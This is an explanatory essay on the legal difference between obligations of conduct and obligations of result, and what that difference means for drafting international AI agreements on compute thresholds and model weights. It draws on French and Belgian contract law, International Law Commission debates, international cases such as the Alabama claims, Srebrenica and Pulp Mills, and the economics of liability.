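# Obligations of Conduct and Obligations of Result in International AI Agreements

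## What is the difference between promising conduct and promising a result?

In international agreements, an obligation of result is a duty to bring about or maintain a stated outcome. A state that misses the outcome has broken its promise unless a recognised excuse applies. An obligation of conduct is a duty to make a required effort or take required measures. A state that does so has kept its promise even if what it was trying to prevent still happens. This difference determines what a complaining state has to prove, and who bears the loss when everyone was careful and things still went wrong.

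Drafters of international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) face this choice in almost every clause. These clauses tend to concern compute, model weights and frontier developers. Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI systems, which engineers often count in FLOP (arithmetic operations). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Frontier developers are the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most are private companies, so a government that signs a clause about frontier training is usually making a promise about what somebody else will do.

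A clause that limits the size of training runs could be written in two ways. Each party could promise that no training run above the threshold will take place on its territory, or it could promise to take all available measures to prevent one. In a dispute, the difference between these similar-sounding promises would quickly matter, for reasons that French lawyers worked out about a century ago.

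### The doctor and the carrier

The French jurist René Demogue proposed the distinction in 1925, in the fifth volume of a treatise on obligations. Colson (2024), in *Le point sur les obligations de moyens et de résultat*, describes how legal scholars used it to resolve a contradiction in the Napoleonic Civil Code. Article 1137 required a person who looks after a thing to give it all the care of a "bon père de famille", the sensible head of a household, and anyone who could show that care was not liable. Article 1147 made a debtor pay damages unless he could prove that an outside cause had stopped him from performing, so care was no defence. Demogue's scheme lets both articles stand, because Article 1137 governs promises of conduct and Article 1147 governs promises of a result.

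Diesse (2004), in *Les applications de l'article 1147 du Code civil de 1804 à 2004*, considers a second origin of the distinction no less convincing than the first. Demogue, who preferred studying court decisions to parsing the Code, noticed that a debtor sometimes owed only average diligence and sometimes owed a precise act. He called the first an obligation of means, which international lawyers now mostly call an obligation of conduct, and the second an obligation of result.

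The usual example of a promise of conduct is a doctor's promise to a patient. In 1925 Madame Mercier had two series of X-ray treatments for a nose complaint. She developed radiation damage to her face and sued the radiologist in 1929. France's highest civil court ruled in 1936 that a doctor's contract with a patient is a promise to give conscientious, attentive care in line with the established findings of science. It does not include a promise to cure the patient, because no doctor can be certain of a cure.

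A carrier, by contrast, is liable under Belgian commercial law if people or goods don't arrive within the agreed time, except in cases of accident or force majeure (an overwhelming outside event). It is also liable for loss or damage unless it proves an outside cause. A customer whose goods are lost therefore doesn't have to show what the carrier did wrong.

Belgium's new Civil Code, in force since January 2023, defines both kinds of obligation, and much of the difference between them concerns proof. A debtor who promises conduct must take all the care of a prudent and reasonable person, and the creditor must prove fault. If a debtor promises a result and doesn't achieve it, the law presumes fault, and the debtor avoids liability only by showing force majeure. Demogue himself, as Diesse quotes him from 1928, thought that contractual liability always rested on proof of fault and that the type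 of obligation only made the proof easier or harder.

Real contracts don't all fit these two categories. Colson counts six grades of promise in Belgian case law and scholarship. The strictest is the guarantee, where not even force majeure excuses the debtor; the classic example is the seller's warranty against hidden defects. A middle grade is the softened obligation of result, under which the creditor only has to show that the result was not achieved, but the debtor can avoid liability by proving that it was not at fault. This grade has some appeal for a treaty between governments that cannot observe what happens inside each other's ministries, because it keeps the standard of care but moves the burden of proof to the party that has the files.

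### The same choice in a clause on training runs

Suppose a company in state A trains a model at three times the threshold and spreads the work over several data centres so that nobody notices. State B works this out a year later from chip purchases and electricity records.

Under the clause that promises no such run, B has to establish that the run happened, that it happened on A's territory, and that it exceeded the size limit. None of this is easy, but the quality of A's inspections makes no difference to whether A broke its promise. A can still invoke the excuses that international law allows for any breach, such as force majeure, which means an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes performance materially impossible. A might be excused if a rebel army held the data centre, but probably not if a domestic company fooled the ministry, since A could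 have looked harder.

Under the clause on all available measures, B has to prove everything it had to prove before and also identify an available measure that A did not take. To do so, it needs to know what A's regulators knew, what powers and budget they had, and whether anyone followed up on the odd electricity bill. A holds nearly all of that evidence. If nobody ever finds out how the company got around the rules, the missing evidence counts against B. Colson makes the same point about private contracts, where the type of obligation also determines who bears the risk when the cause of the damage is unknown.

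Which clause is stricter depends on the facts. Suppose A passes no law and hires no inspectors, but no company on its territory happens to train a large model. A has kept the result clause by luck, but it has done nothing that the conduct clause requires. If the treaty makes the measures themselves the duty, B can complain before any forbidden run takes place.

In May 1999, the International Law Commission, the body of jurists that codifies international law for the United Nations, debated obligations of conduct and obligations of result. One member, Constantin Economides, said many states had the wrong impression that obligations of conduct never entail responsibility. According to the Commission's *Summary record of the 2571st meeting* (1999), he wanted the Commission to make clear to them that these are legal obligations too, and that a state can breach them by failing to exercise diligence.

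### Three points on one causal chain

Even a doctor owes some results. Colson cites a Belgian court that treated operating on the correct knee as an obligation of result, because chance plays so little part in it. Likewise, a lawyer promises only to try to win the case, but has an obligation of result to meet the filing deadline. Within one job, a person can owe care in pursuing the client's final goal and fixed results for some of the steps towards it.

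An AI agreement has the same structure, which can be laid out as a chain. The chain ends in the final harm, for example a model that helps someone release a dangerous pathogen in another country. The step before that is a precursor result, a checkable state of affairs that leads toward the harm or away from it, such as the absence of any training run above a set size. Earlier still is a required measure, which the government carries out itself, such as putting a licensing law into force or sending inspectors to data centres.

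The clause "no training run above the threshold" can be classified either way. Relative to the harm it is meant to prevent, it looks like an obligation of conduct, because the parties promised to take a precaution, not that AI would hurt nobody. A state that enforced the limit is not in breach if a smaller model causes a catastrophe. But for the ministry that has to enforce it, the same clause is plainly an obligation of result, since a prohibited run can still take place even if the ministry does everything right.

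A duty to adopt a measure can also be an obligation of result. "Each party shall have a licensing law in force by 1 January" concerns what the government does, so in ordinary speech it is about conduct. Demogue would have called it an obligation of result, because compliance depends on whether the law is in force on that date, not on how much effort the parliament made.

So a drafter learns little from the label without also knowing which point on the chain the duty applies to. Each point allows a fixed version of the duty and an effort version. A state can promise that there will be no run above the threshold or promise to try to prevent one, and it can promise to have a licensing law or promise to work towards having one. A fixed duty nearer the government's end of the chain is easier to keep and easier to check, but it is less closely connected to the harm. A state may take every required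 measure while the danger grows in areas the measures don't cover.

### How the terms changed places

The Commission dropped the distinction from its own work because of confusion about the location. Roberto Ago, an Italian jurist, was its Special Rapporteur on state responsibility, the law that governs what follows when a state breaks an international obligation. He wanted the draft to sort obligations by type, and the Commission provisionally adopted his articles 20 and 21 in 1976 and article 23 in 1978.

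Draft article 20 covered obligations that require a state to adopt "a particular course of conduct". A state breached such an obligation by departing from that course, regardless of the result. Draft article 21 covered obligations to achieve a specified result by means the state chose. A state breached one of these by failing to achieve the result. Under the article's second paragraph, if the obligation allowed the state to achieve an equivalent result later, there was no breach until the state had failed to achieve that too. Draft article 23 covered obligations to prevent a given event, also by means the state chose, and a state breached one only if the event occurred.

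Ago's usage nearly reverses the meanings the terms had in the examples of the doctor and the carrier. Demogue's obligation of conduct is the more lenient kind, because the doctor chooses the treatment and is not liable for a failed cure. Under Ago's version, the state has no choice of means and any deviation is a breach. His obligation of result is less strict, since it lets the state choose its method and sometimes try again. The duty to have the licensing law in force by 1 January is therefore an obligation of result in Demogue's sense and an obligation of conduct in Ago's. Both distinctions are real, but Demogue asked whether the debtor is liable for failure despite taking care, while Ago asked whether the rule prescribes the means.

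The German member Bruno Simma observed in 1999 that this reversal had gone unnoticed for many years, and suggested that the Commission should perhaps take comparative law more seriously. He also mildly criticized French colleagues who equate all civil law with French law, pointing out that the distinction has hardly any place in German law.

By then the classification had attracted heavy criticism. Dupuy (1999), in *Reviewing the difficulties of codification*, thought it useless because it was "too rigid and too approximate". Robert Rosenstock, the American member, read that line out to the Commission with approval. Dupuy suggested the terms "obligation to endeavour" and "obligation to achieve", which would have avoided most of the confusion, but they did not catch on.

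James Crawford, who held Ago's old post in 1999, had several objections to the distinction. One was that many obligations fit neither category. Simma, who was friendlier to the distinction, agreed and gave the example of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which combines the two by requiring each state to take steps, to the maximum of its available resources, towards the full realisation of the rights. Crawford had also searched very hard for judges who relied on Ago's categories. In the record of the debate he could cite only Stephen Schwebel, whose dissent in the *ELSI* case had no effect on the majority.

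Crawford was most critical of the second-chance paragraph of article 21. The official commentary implied that a state could violate a human right, compensate the victim afterwards, and so never have been in breach, which he found unacceptable. A violation is still a breach even if the state later pays compensation. Rosenstock added that taking the distinction seriously would sometimes give "tragically wrong results", citing torture. Economides defended the paragraph with the example of a state that owes its neighbour a quantity of water from one river, cuts the supply, and makes it up from another. That seems fair for water, but it is hard to see how the rule could be general if defending it depends on carefully chosen examples.

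These complaints reflected a structural objection. International lawyers separate primary rules, which set out what states must do, from secondary rules, which determine what follows when they don't. The International Law Commission was writing secondary rules, but whether a duty requires success or effort is part of the primary rule and has to be settled by the treaty that created the duty. One member of the Commission disagreed two meetings later, arguing that sorting obligations was difficult but necessary because international responsibility was so closely tied to the breach of an obligation. Simma held that the distinction has "cognitive rather than normative" value, meaning that it helps people interpret a rule but should not itself be one.

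That view largely prevailed. The International Law Commission's drafting committee cut the chapter on breach from eleven articles to five, which Germany's delegate welcomed, according to the UN Sixth Committee's *Summary record of the 23rd meeting* (1999). Under the one general test in the final articles of 2001, a state is in breach when its act does not conform to what the obligation requires, regardless of the obligation's "origin or character". The Commission's commentary explains that standards such as fault, negligence or lack of due diligence vary from one context to another, and that the Commission was not laying down a presumption in favour of any of them.

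If a clause on training runs in an AI agreement does not make clear whether a party must succeed or only make an effort, the law of state responsibility supplies no default, and a tribunal will have to decide from the words of the treaty. Writing "this is an obligation of conduct" into the text would be of limited help, because a reader who learned the term from Ago could take it to mean the strict form.

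### From "shall not permit" to "should endeavour"

Treaty drafters use stock phrases that range from demanding to barely binding. The last column of the table below applies each phrase to the imagined training run in state A.

| Wording | Where something like it appears | What state B would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| "shall not permit" | Chemical Weapons Convention, on banned activities in places under a state's control | On a plain reading, that the run took place |
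| "shall ensure" | UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, on deep seabed mining | The run, or the run plus poor diligence, depending on how a tribunal reads "ensure" |
| "all necessary measures" | The same convention, on pollution that spreads to other states | That A left out a measure the situation called for |
| "as far as practicable" | The same convention, on assessing planned activities | That A left out a measure it could realistically have taken |
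| "should endeavour" | Paris Agreement, on long-term climate strategies ("should strive") | Nothing would suffice, because there is no legal duty to breach |

Down the table, the state's promise shifts from an outcome to an attempt. Whether the promise is legally binding also changes, and that depends mostly on whether the text uses "shall" or "should". The two can vary independently. For example, "shall endeavour" creates a binding duty to try, while "should ensure" expresses a non-binding hope for a result.

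*Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023) draws attention to a sentence in a 2015 report by a group of government experts at the UN who were working on rules for cyberspace. Under that sentence, states "must not" use proxies to commit internationally wrongful acts with digital technology, and "should seek to ensure" that non-state actors do not use their territory for such acts. The first half covers the state's own behaviour and is absolute. The second half covers other people's behaviour, and the experts softened it twice, with "should" and with "seek to". Governments are much more willing to accept absolute obligations for their own acts than for those of private parties, which matters for AI agreements because frontier developers are often private parties.

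The best-known case in which a single verb mattered is Article 4(4) of the Paris Agreement on climate change. On 12 December 2015, the last day of the conference, the French presidency circulated a final text under which developed countries "shall" continue taking the lead by undertaking economy-wide absolute emission reduction targets. The American delegation objected because the Obama administration planned to join without asking the Senate, which was unlikely to consent, and a legally binding target would have weakened its case for doing so. In the closing session, the secretariat read out a list of technical corrections, one of which changed "shall" to "should", and the parties adopted the agreement minutes later.

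The paragraph still describes a result, an absolute target for the whole economy, but a developed country could no longer breach the treaty by not having one. The neighbouring Article 4(2) kept "shall" for two other duties. Each party must prepare, communicate and maintain a national contribution, which is a fixed duty that anyone can check. Each party must also pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" what the contribution sets out, which is a binding duty of effort. Article 4(2) does not oblige a party to hit its own target, so the negotiators left the emission cuts themselves to political pressure.

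An AI agreement could easily end up with the same arrangement. Its parties might accept a firm duty to report large training runs and a duty to take measures against the dangerous ones, but say only that they "should" observe the limit itself. Whether that would be a poor bargain depends on the measures, but a reader who skimmed the text for the word "limit" would wrongly think the limit was binding.

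### Due diligence of states and of companies

Most of the middle rungs raise the question of how much effort is enough. International lawyers judge many obligations of conduct by due diligence, the level of care that a state owes in the circumstances. That level depends on the risk, what the state knew and what it was able to do. Duties of prevention are usually like the doctor's promise. The International Law Commission, as quoted in *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace*, holds that they usually require states to take all reasonable or necessary measures against an event, "but without warranting that the event will not occur".

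Corporate due diligence is different from a state's duty of due diligence. It is a firm's own process for finding and reducing risks, including the risk that its business contributes to human rights abuses. A frontier developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities before release is doing corporate due diligence, but its testing is not an act of its government. If a treaty requires a country to legislate and the country has no AI law, it could be in breach even if the firm tests very well. Conversely, a government that licensed, inspected and prosecuted vigorously may have met its standard even though one firm's safety tests were a sham. The two are connected when a state meets part of its own duty by passing a law that requires companies to carry out corporate due diligence.

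For states, due diligence also depends on some other duty, because it measures how well a state performs that duty. Governments disagree about whether such a duty exists in cyberspace. More than 25 states have referred to due diligence there as a binding obligation, while Argentina and Israel deny that any such rule exists at present, and the United States and the United Kingdom have not found enough state practice to establish one. A country hit by ransomware from abroad may therefore have to argue about whether the other government owed it any care before it can argue about whether that care was good enough. The parties to an AI agreement can avoid the first argument by writing the duty into the text.

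## How do tribunals decide whether a state has done enough?

Governments bound by a treaty's duty of care can still disagree about whether one of them took enough care. No international tribunal seems to have decided such a case about AI. The closest decisions concern Confederate warships, a genocide, a pulp mill and greenhouse gases. All of them deal with what a government must do about people or companies that are not part of it, a category that usually includes the frontier developers it hosts.

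### The ship numbered 290

During the American Civil War, the Confederacy obtained warships from private British shipyards, although Britain had declared itself neutral. The most notorious was the *Alabama*, built in Liverpool. American diplomats warned the British government about the ship during its construction, but the order to detain it came too late. The ship sailed to the Azores, where two other vessels from Britain delivered its equipment and arms. By one count, it captured and destroyed seventy American vessels.

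In 1871 Britain and the United States agreed to send the *Alabama* claims to five arbitrators, who would be bound by three rules. One rule required a neutral government to use "due diligence" to stop anyone from fitting out or arming a warship on its territory if it had reasonable ground to believe the ship would fight a country with which it was at peace. The Geneva tribunal held in *The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims* (1872) that a government must exercise this care "in exact proportion to the risks" that its failure would create for either side in the war. A warship at sea in the Atlantic posed a large risk, so the arbitrators expected a great deal of care from Britain.

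All five arbitrators, including the British one, found Britain at fault over the *Alabama*. Britain had ignored the warnings until it was too late, pursued the ship feebly after its escape, and then let it use colonial ports. It paid $15.5 million in gold to settle the American claims as a whole. Britain had also pleaded that its own law gave it too little power to act, but the arbitrators rejected this excuse. By the same logic, a government that has signed an AI agreement could not defend itself by saying that its inspectors have no legal right to enter a data centre, since its parliament could have given them one.

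The arbitrators held Britain responsible for only part of the cruise of another ship, the *Shenandoah*. It left London as a merchant vessel called the *Sea King* and became a Confederate warship near Madeira. The arbitrators agreed unanimously that Britain had shown no lack of care up to that point. When the ship later called at Melbourne, its officers secretly recruited men and the local authorities were negligent. By three votes to two, the arbitrators held Britain responsible for everything the ship did after it left Melbourne on 18 February 1865. If Britain had been under an obligation of result, it would probably have had to pay for the whole cruise.

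The Melbourne finding also shows that a tribunal may consider negligence even when a rule is worded absolutely. The rule about ports required a neutral government "not to permit or suffer" either side to use its ports as a naval base or to recruit men there, and it did not mention diligence. On a literal reading, a single recruit might have been enough for a breach. But before finding that Britain had broken the rule, the arbitrators recorded that the authorities had been negligent. Drafters who write "shall not permit" into an AI agreement and mean it absolutely should probably add that taking care is no defence.

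### Serbia and Srebrenica

The International Court of Justice (2007), the UN's court for disputes between states, set out the best-known modern test in its judgment on Bosnia's claim against Serbia. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces took the enclave of Srebrenica and killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys. Serbia had close political, military and financial links with those forces. The Court found that Serbia had not committed genocide or been complicit in it, but had broken its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent it.

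Paragraph 430 of the judgment describes that duty as one of conduct. A state must use all means reasonably available to it, and it is responsible if it "manifestly failed" to take measures within its power that might have helped. What is within its power depends above all on its capacity to influence the people who might commit the crime. To assess that capacity, the judges considered geographical distance and political and other links. They added that a state may act only as far as international law allows. Serbia's influence over the Bosnian Serbs was unlike that of any other party to the Convention. In an AI case, a government would have far more influence over a company with headquarters and data centres on its territory than over one that only sells a chatbot there.

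The outcome also depended on what the Serbian authorities knew. Complicity would have required proof that they knew a genocide was coming or under way, and Bosnia could not prove that. For the duty to prevent, it was enough that they knew, or should normally have known, of a serious danger. On 14 July 1995 the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, had told the Serbian president, Slobodan Milošević, of his grave concern. An American general, Wesley Clark, later testified that Milošević said he had warned the Bosnian Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, "not to do this", and that Mladić had not listened. Milošević denied saying this, but the Court treated the reported warning as a sign that he understood the danger.

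Serbia claimed that it had been powerless, but the judges found this hard to reconcile with its influence. They also held that a state that doesn't make its best efforts breaks its duty even if it can prove those efforts would have failed, partly because several states acting together might have succeeded where one could not. A government that ignores a forbidden training run could therefore gain little by arguing that the company would have trained the model abroad anyway.

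The Court said in paragraph 429 that it was interpreting only the Genocide Convention, not setting a test for every treaty about prevention. Some of its wording may not carry over to other treaties, especially "manifestly", which seems to leave room for ordinary mistakes. When the Court described obligations of conduct in general terms in 2025, it left that word out.

### A pulp mill on a shared river

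The *Pulp Mills* case of 2010 is a closer match for AI because the suspected polluter was a private company. Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on its bank of the River Uruguay, which forms part of its border with Argentina. A Finnish company, Botnia, built one of them. Argentina complained to the International Court of Justice that Uruguay had not followed the consultation procedure in a 1975 treaty between the two countries or protected the river from pollution.

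In paragraph 101 the Court held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid activities on its territory that cause significant damage to another state's environment. In paragraph 197 it explained that the state must adopt suitable rules, enforce them vigilantly, and supervise both public and private operators, for example by monitoring them. Passing a licensing law without enforcing it would therefore not be enough.

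Argentina won its procedural claim because Uruguay had authorised the mills before informing the two countries' joint river commission, but it lost its pollution claim. The judges compared the Botnia mill with the river commission's standards and a European Commission document on the best available techniques in the pulp and paper industry. They found no conclusive evidence that Uruguay had taken too little care. Argentina had asked for the mill to be dismantled but received only a declaration that Uruguay had broken the procedural rules. Argentina could prove that Uruguay had skipped a specific required step, but even after years of argument about water samples, it could not prove that Uruguay had been careless.

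### The climate opinions

In May 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which interprets the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, advised a group of small island states on climate change. It found that greenhouse gas emissions pollute the sea and that states must therefore take all necessary measures against them. It called for a stringent standard of due diligence because the harm could be serious and irreversible. In paragraph 235 it said that a diligent state has a national system with legislation, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement, and is vigilant enough to make that system work.

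The International Court of Justice gave its own climate opinion in July 2025, at the request of the UN General Assembly. Advisory opinions do not bind states as judgments do, but this one carries unusual weight. The American Society of International Law counts it as only the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in the Court's nearly eighty years. The Court relied on both *Pulp Mills* and the 2024 opinion, and it used the Srebrenica judgment to explain why the standard varies with a state's circumstances. In 2007 the Court had warned against reading too much into that judgment, but it has since applied the reasoning elsewhere.

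Governments disagreed about whether the Paris Agreement contains obligations of conduct or of result, so the Court also had to address that distinction. In paragraph 208, it defined the two kinds much as Demogue did. It called the distinction useful but not "impermeable", and said that neither kind is always more onerous.

The same paragraph then makes obligations of result more demanding than they look. A duty to adopt policies is an obligation of result, but the policy has to be able to achieve its goal, and adopting one as "a mere formality" is a breach. Under this reasoning, a party that had to have a licensing law in force by 1 January would be in breach if it passed an unworkable one on 31 December. The drawback is that nobody can check compliance with a fixed duty just by looking at the statute book, because someone must also judge whether the statute is any good.

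The Court treated national climate plans the same way. It held that each party to the Paris Agreement must do its utmost to make its plan reflect its "highest possible ambition", although the treaty says only that a plan "will" do so, not that it "shall". It rejected some governments' argument that the content of their plans was up to them. If an AI agreement calls for national safety plans but does not specify their content, its parties should not assume that they are free to decide it themselves.

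### What counts, and whether it counts equally

The decisions point to six factors.

| Factor | What a tribunal asks | Does it vary by state? |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity and likelihood of harm | How bad could it be, and how probable is it? | No, if the activity is the same |
| Current science | What did the best evidence show at the time? | The evidence does not, but access to it does |
| International standards | What do treaties and technical bodies recommend? | Mostly not |
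| Knowledge | What did officials know, and what should they have known? | Yes, but ignorance is not always an excuse |
| Capacity | What money, staff, technology and influence did the state have? | Yes |
| Enforcement in practice | Did anyone inspect, follow up and punish? | Every state must enforce, but the scale varies |

A tribunal considers the gravity and likelihood of harm together, and the higher they are, the more care every state owes. This is the Geneva arbitrators' rule in modern language, and the 2011 seabed mining opinion also supports it. A small chance of a catastrophe can therefore call for as much care as a large chance of moderate damage. Harm can also build up from many acts that look insignificant on their own. According to paragraph 276 of the 2025 opinion, a state must assess such cumulative effects even where nobody can work out each country's share.

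The due diligence standard changes with scientific knowledge. Precautions that were adequate when a government adopted them may become inadequate when researchers discover a new danger or a better safeguard. AI systems change much faster than pulp mills, so this could happen within a year. Due diligence also requires a government to look for the information it needs to assess the risk, so it can't protect itself by not asking questions.

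Limited capacity is the main factor that works in a state's favour. The Court accepted in 2025 that a country without the resources to obtain scientific information or act on it may not be at fault for failing to take precautions. In the *Alabama* award, however, Britain's lack of legal powers did not help it, probably a different case because any country can change its own law, whereas a poor country can't quickly train or hire more engineers. A wealthy state with several frontier developers would find it hard to plead a lack of either resources or legal powers.

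### When does the breach happen?

A government might stop inspecting data centres in January, and a company might start a forbidden run in June. If the duty is to prevent the run, the government may not be in breach until June.

The International Court of Justice adopted this rule in paragraph 431 of the Srebrenica judgment. The duty to act begins as soon as a state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk. But the state breaches the duty only when genocide begins, so a state that did nothing has not broken the law if genocide never begins. The judges relied on Article 14(3) of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, under which the breach of an obligation to prevent a given event "occurs when the event occurs". The Commission had dropped Ago's categories, but this provision preserves the main idea of his draft article 23.

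The rule makes some sense, because it is odd to say that a state has already broken a promise to prevent something that hasn't happened. It is also tolerable when money can repair the damage, since the victim can claim compensation afterwards. The rule is much more dangerous for events like the release of an engineered pathogen. Until the release, a worried neighbour cannot establish a breach of the duty to prevent it. The neighbour therefore cannot lawfully take countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts of pressure that international law permits only against a state already in breach. After the release, the neighbour has a good legal claim, but the claim is of very little use to it.

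A court can sometimes intervene earlier by issuing a provisional order in a pending case. In April 1993, more than two years before Srebrenica, the International Court of Justice ordered Yugoslavia, whose responsibility Serbia later bore, to take all measures within its power to prevent genocide. In 2007, the court found that Yugoslavia had also disobeyed this order. The order did not protect the people of Srebrenica, though it gave Bosnia another legal argument.

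If the precaution is itself the duty, a state can be in breach before any harm occurs. In 2015 the same Court held that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road along the San Juan River without first assessing its environmental impact. Nicaragua had failed to prove that the road caused it significant harm, but Costa Rica was in breach once it went ahead without the assessment. The 2025 opinion also describes a failure to use all available means as wrongful without saying that damage must follow, but it is not a good test of the point because the Court had already found that emissions were causing significant harm.

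Careful drafting can avoid most of this difficulty. If a treaty requires states to investigate every credible warning within thirty days, a state that has not done so is in breach on day thirty-one, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Drafters can also require states to prevent an event early in the causal chain, such as an oversized training run. Under Article 14(3), the breach still occurs only when the event does, but that is when the run begins rather than when somebody misuses the model.

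### Who has to prove what

The complaining state normally has to prove its case. In the Srebrenica proceedings, the Court required a high level of certainty because the allegation was so serious. It also declined Bosnia's request to make Serbia produce uncensored records of its Supreme Defence Council. This is discouraging for a claimant like state B, which needs evidence from state A's files.

The claimant has a stronger case once it has shown that the other state knew of the danger and could have acted. In paragraph 438, the judges observed that Serbia "has not shown that it took any initiative" to prevent the massacre. They did not formally shift the burden of proof, but a government accused of doing nothing will have trouble defending itself without evidence that it acted.

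Circumstantial evidence can also help a state prove its case. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, mines in Albanian waters had badly damaged two British warships. The International Court of Justice refused to assume that Albania knew about the mines merely because it controlled the waters. But it allowed Britain to rely on inference, since Albania's control made direct evidence hard to get, and it concluded that Albanian lookouts on the coast must have noticed the minelaying. Chip purchases and electricity records could serve as similar evidence in a dispute about a secret training run. This leniency has limits, and in *Pulp Mills* the Court rejected Argentina's argument that a precautionary approach should make Uruguay prove that its mill was safe (para. 164).

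Causation raises a separate problem, because a claimant can prove a breach and still receive only a declaration. The International Court of Justice could find Serbia in breach without deciding whether Serbian pressure would have saved anyone. But it could award compensation only if it was sufficiently certain that the genocide would not have happened had Serbia done its duty. It was not, so Bosnia received no money for the failure to prevent the killings. Obligations of conduct are particularly prone to this outcome. Other people did the harm and several safeguards might have stopped them, which makes the state's failure hard to excuse but also makes it hard to say what difference the state would have made.

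Some claimants succeed at this stage. The *Alabama* was in an English port while the government hesitated, so it was fairly obvious that a timely order would have kept it there. In 2022 the International Court of Justice went further and reversed the burden on causation in part of a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Uganda had occupied the Congolese district of Ituri, so it had to show that particular injuries there did not result from its failure to keep order. The Court ordered Uganda to pay $325 million for all the damage covered by the judgment. A claimant in an AI case might argue that a government has similar control over the data centres on its territory, but this would be a stretch because the Court based the reversal on military occupation.

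### Two inspectors and a letter

In the dispute between states A and B, A is a fairly wealthy country with forty large data centres. Its licensing law forbids training runs above the threshold without a permit and lets inspectors enter any data centre. Its ministry has two inspectors, who have visited six sites in two years. In March, B's embassy writes that one company has bought far more chips than its declared work requires, and that power use at three of the company's sites rises and falls together. An official acknowledges the letter and files it. In September, the company finishes a run at three times the threshold. The treaty requires each party to "take all necessary measures to prevent" such runs.

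The letter will probably be the decisive evidence. A serious risk is enough to trigger the duty, and the letter gave A specific reasons to suspect one, even if, as A may argue, it proved nothing. A would also struggle to call the danger trivial, because it had agreed to a threshold in order to prevent runs like this one. A would present its licensing law as its best evidence of care, but that law also gave inspectors the power to enter, so A could not easily argue that it had no means of investigating.

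The size of the inspectorate is harder to judge. B would say that a rich country could afford more than two inspectors, and a tribunal would want to know what similar countries spend and whether any technical body recommends a rate of inspection. But B doesn't need to win this argument, because two inspectors are enough to visit three sites. If a separate clause required A to have a licensing law, B might also argue that the law was a mere formality. That claim looks weaker, because the law gave the inspectors real powers and they occasionally used them.

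A's strongest reply is that the company had hidden the run so well that a visit would have revealed nothing. Under the Srebrenica judgment, A would still be in breach, but this reply could well save it from paying compensation. B would then have a declaration that A broke the treaty, which might be useful if other parties were deciding whether to trust A.

Small changes to the facts would alter the result. If the inspectors had gone to the three sites the next morning and the company had shown them convincing false records, A would be in roughly Britain's position when the *Sea King* left London, and would probably win. Without the letter, B would have to prove that A should have noticed the run on its own, and the number of inspectors would become the main issue. If A were much poorer, it could plead lack of capacity to explain its small inspectorate, but that would hardly excuse its failure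 to respond properly to the letter, since it could still have questioned the company or asked B for help.

### Is the standard too vague to follow?

These decisions require care to be proportionate, adequate, vigilant and sometimes stringent, but none of them specifies how many inspectors a state must hire. Tribunals also judge care after the event, when it is easy to pick out the one letter in a hundred that mattered. In the *Alabama* case, the two governments did not write the rules until six years after the war, and Britain maintained that they had not been law when the ship sailed. Even with hindsight and full files, the arbitrators split three to two over Melbourne.

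The objection is weakest for serious failures. A government that has no law, does not enforce the law it has, or ignores a specific warning could predict from any of these decisions that it would lose. Outside standards can settle some of the remaining cases. In *Pulp Mills*, the river commission and the European Commission had already published standards for how clean a pulp mill should be, so the judges did not have to set their own.

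In *'Handle with Care'*, Coco and Dias (2024) argue that existing duties of due diligence apply to AI technologies, including a duty to act against harmful uses of a state's territory that it knows or should know about. The measures they propose include impact assessments, testing, continued oversight, human involvement and regulation. They also point out that some rules require a specific result as a form of diligence, such as carrying out an environmental impact assessment. A state can plan to meet such a requirement even if it can't be sure whether a tribunal will find the rest of its efforts adequate.

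The reply depends on good standards, though, and AI has fewer of them than medicine or climate policy. The French court that decided Madame Mercier's case in 1936 could measure a doctor's care against the established findings of science. The International Court of Justice could rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Governments review that panel's summaries for policymakers line by line, but they have not yet given any report on AI the same standing, and researchers still disagree about which tests show that a model is safe. A tribunal judging an AI ministry today would have to fill more gaps itself than the judges in *Pulp Mills* did. Governments that want to avoid this could agree on the missing figures in an annex, starting with how often inspectors must visit each data centre.

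## When does each form work better, and how can effort be checked?

An annex of agreed figures would make a duty of care easier to judge. Drafters could also avoid the need to judge care by making a state responsible for the outcome, however hard it tried. Economists have compared these two approaches since the 1970s, mostly for car crashes and factory accidents, and much of what they found applies to treaties.

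### A company with something worth stealing

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, developed much of the theory. His *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) compares two rules. Under strict liability, people who cause harm pay for it regardless of how much care they took, while under a negligence rule they pay only if they took less care than the court requires. Strict liability resembles an obligation of result, and negligence an obligation of conduct. The match isn't exact, because a state can breach an obligation of result without harming anyone, and compensation is only one possible consequence of a breach.

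The theory assumes that people choose whatever costs them least, counting both their precautions and the harm they expect to pay for. A good rule leads them to the level of care that minimizes the total cost to everybody. Some accidents will still happen, because preventing the last few would cost more than the harm they do.

In this invented example, a company stores the weights of a powerful model, and a theft would cause 1,000 in damage to other people. The company can spend 0, 10, 30 or 60 a year on security. The last four columns show the company's own expected cost under different rules, and it will choose the level of spending with the lowest expected cost under the rule that applies.

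| Security spending | Chance of theft | Total cost to society | Liable for every theft, pays in full | Liable for every theft, can pay only 300 | Liable only if it spends under 30, can pay only 300 | Liable only if it spends under 10, can pay only 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 200 | 200 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 10% | 110 | 110 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| 30 | 4% | 70 | 70 | 42 | 30 | 30 |
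| 60 | 3% | 90 | 90 | 69 | 60 | 60 |

The total cost to society is the spending plus the expected loss, so when spending is 10, the total is 10 plus a tenth of 1,000, or 110. Spending 30 is best, because raising spending from 10 to 30 cuts the expected loss by 60, while raising it by another 30 cuts the loss by only 10. Even at the best level, thieves succeed about once in 25 years.

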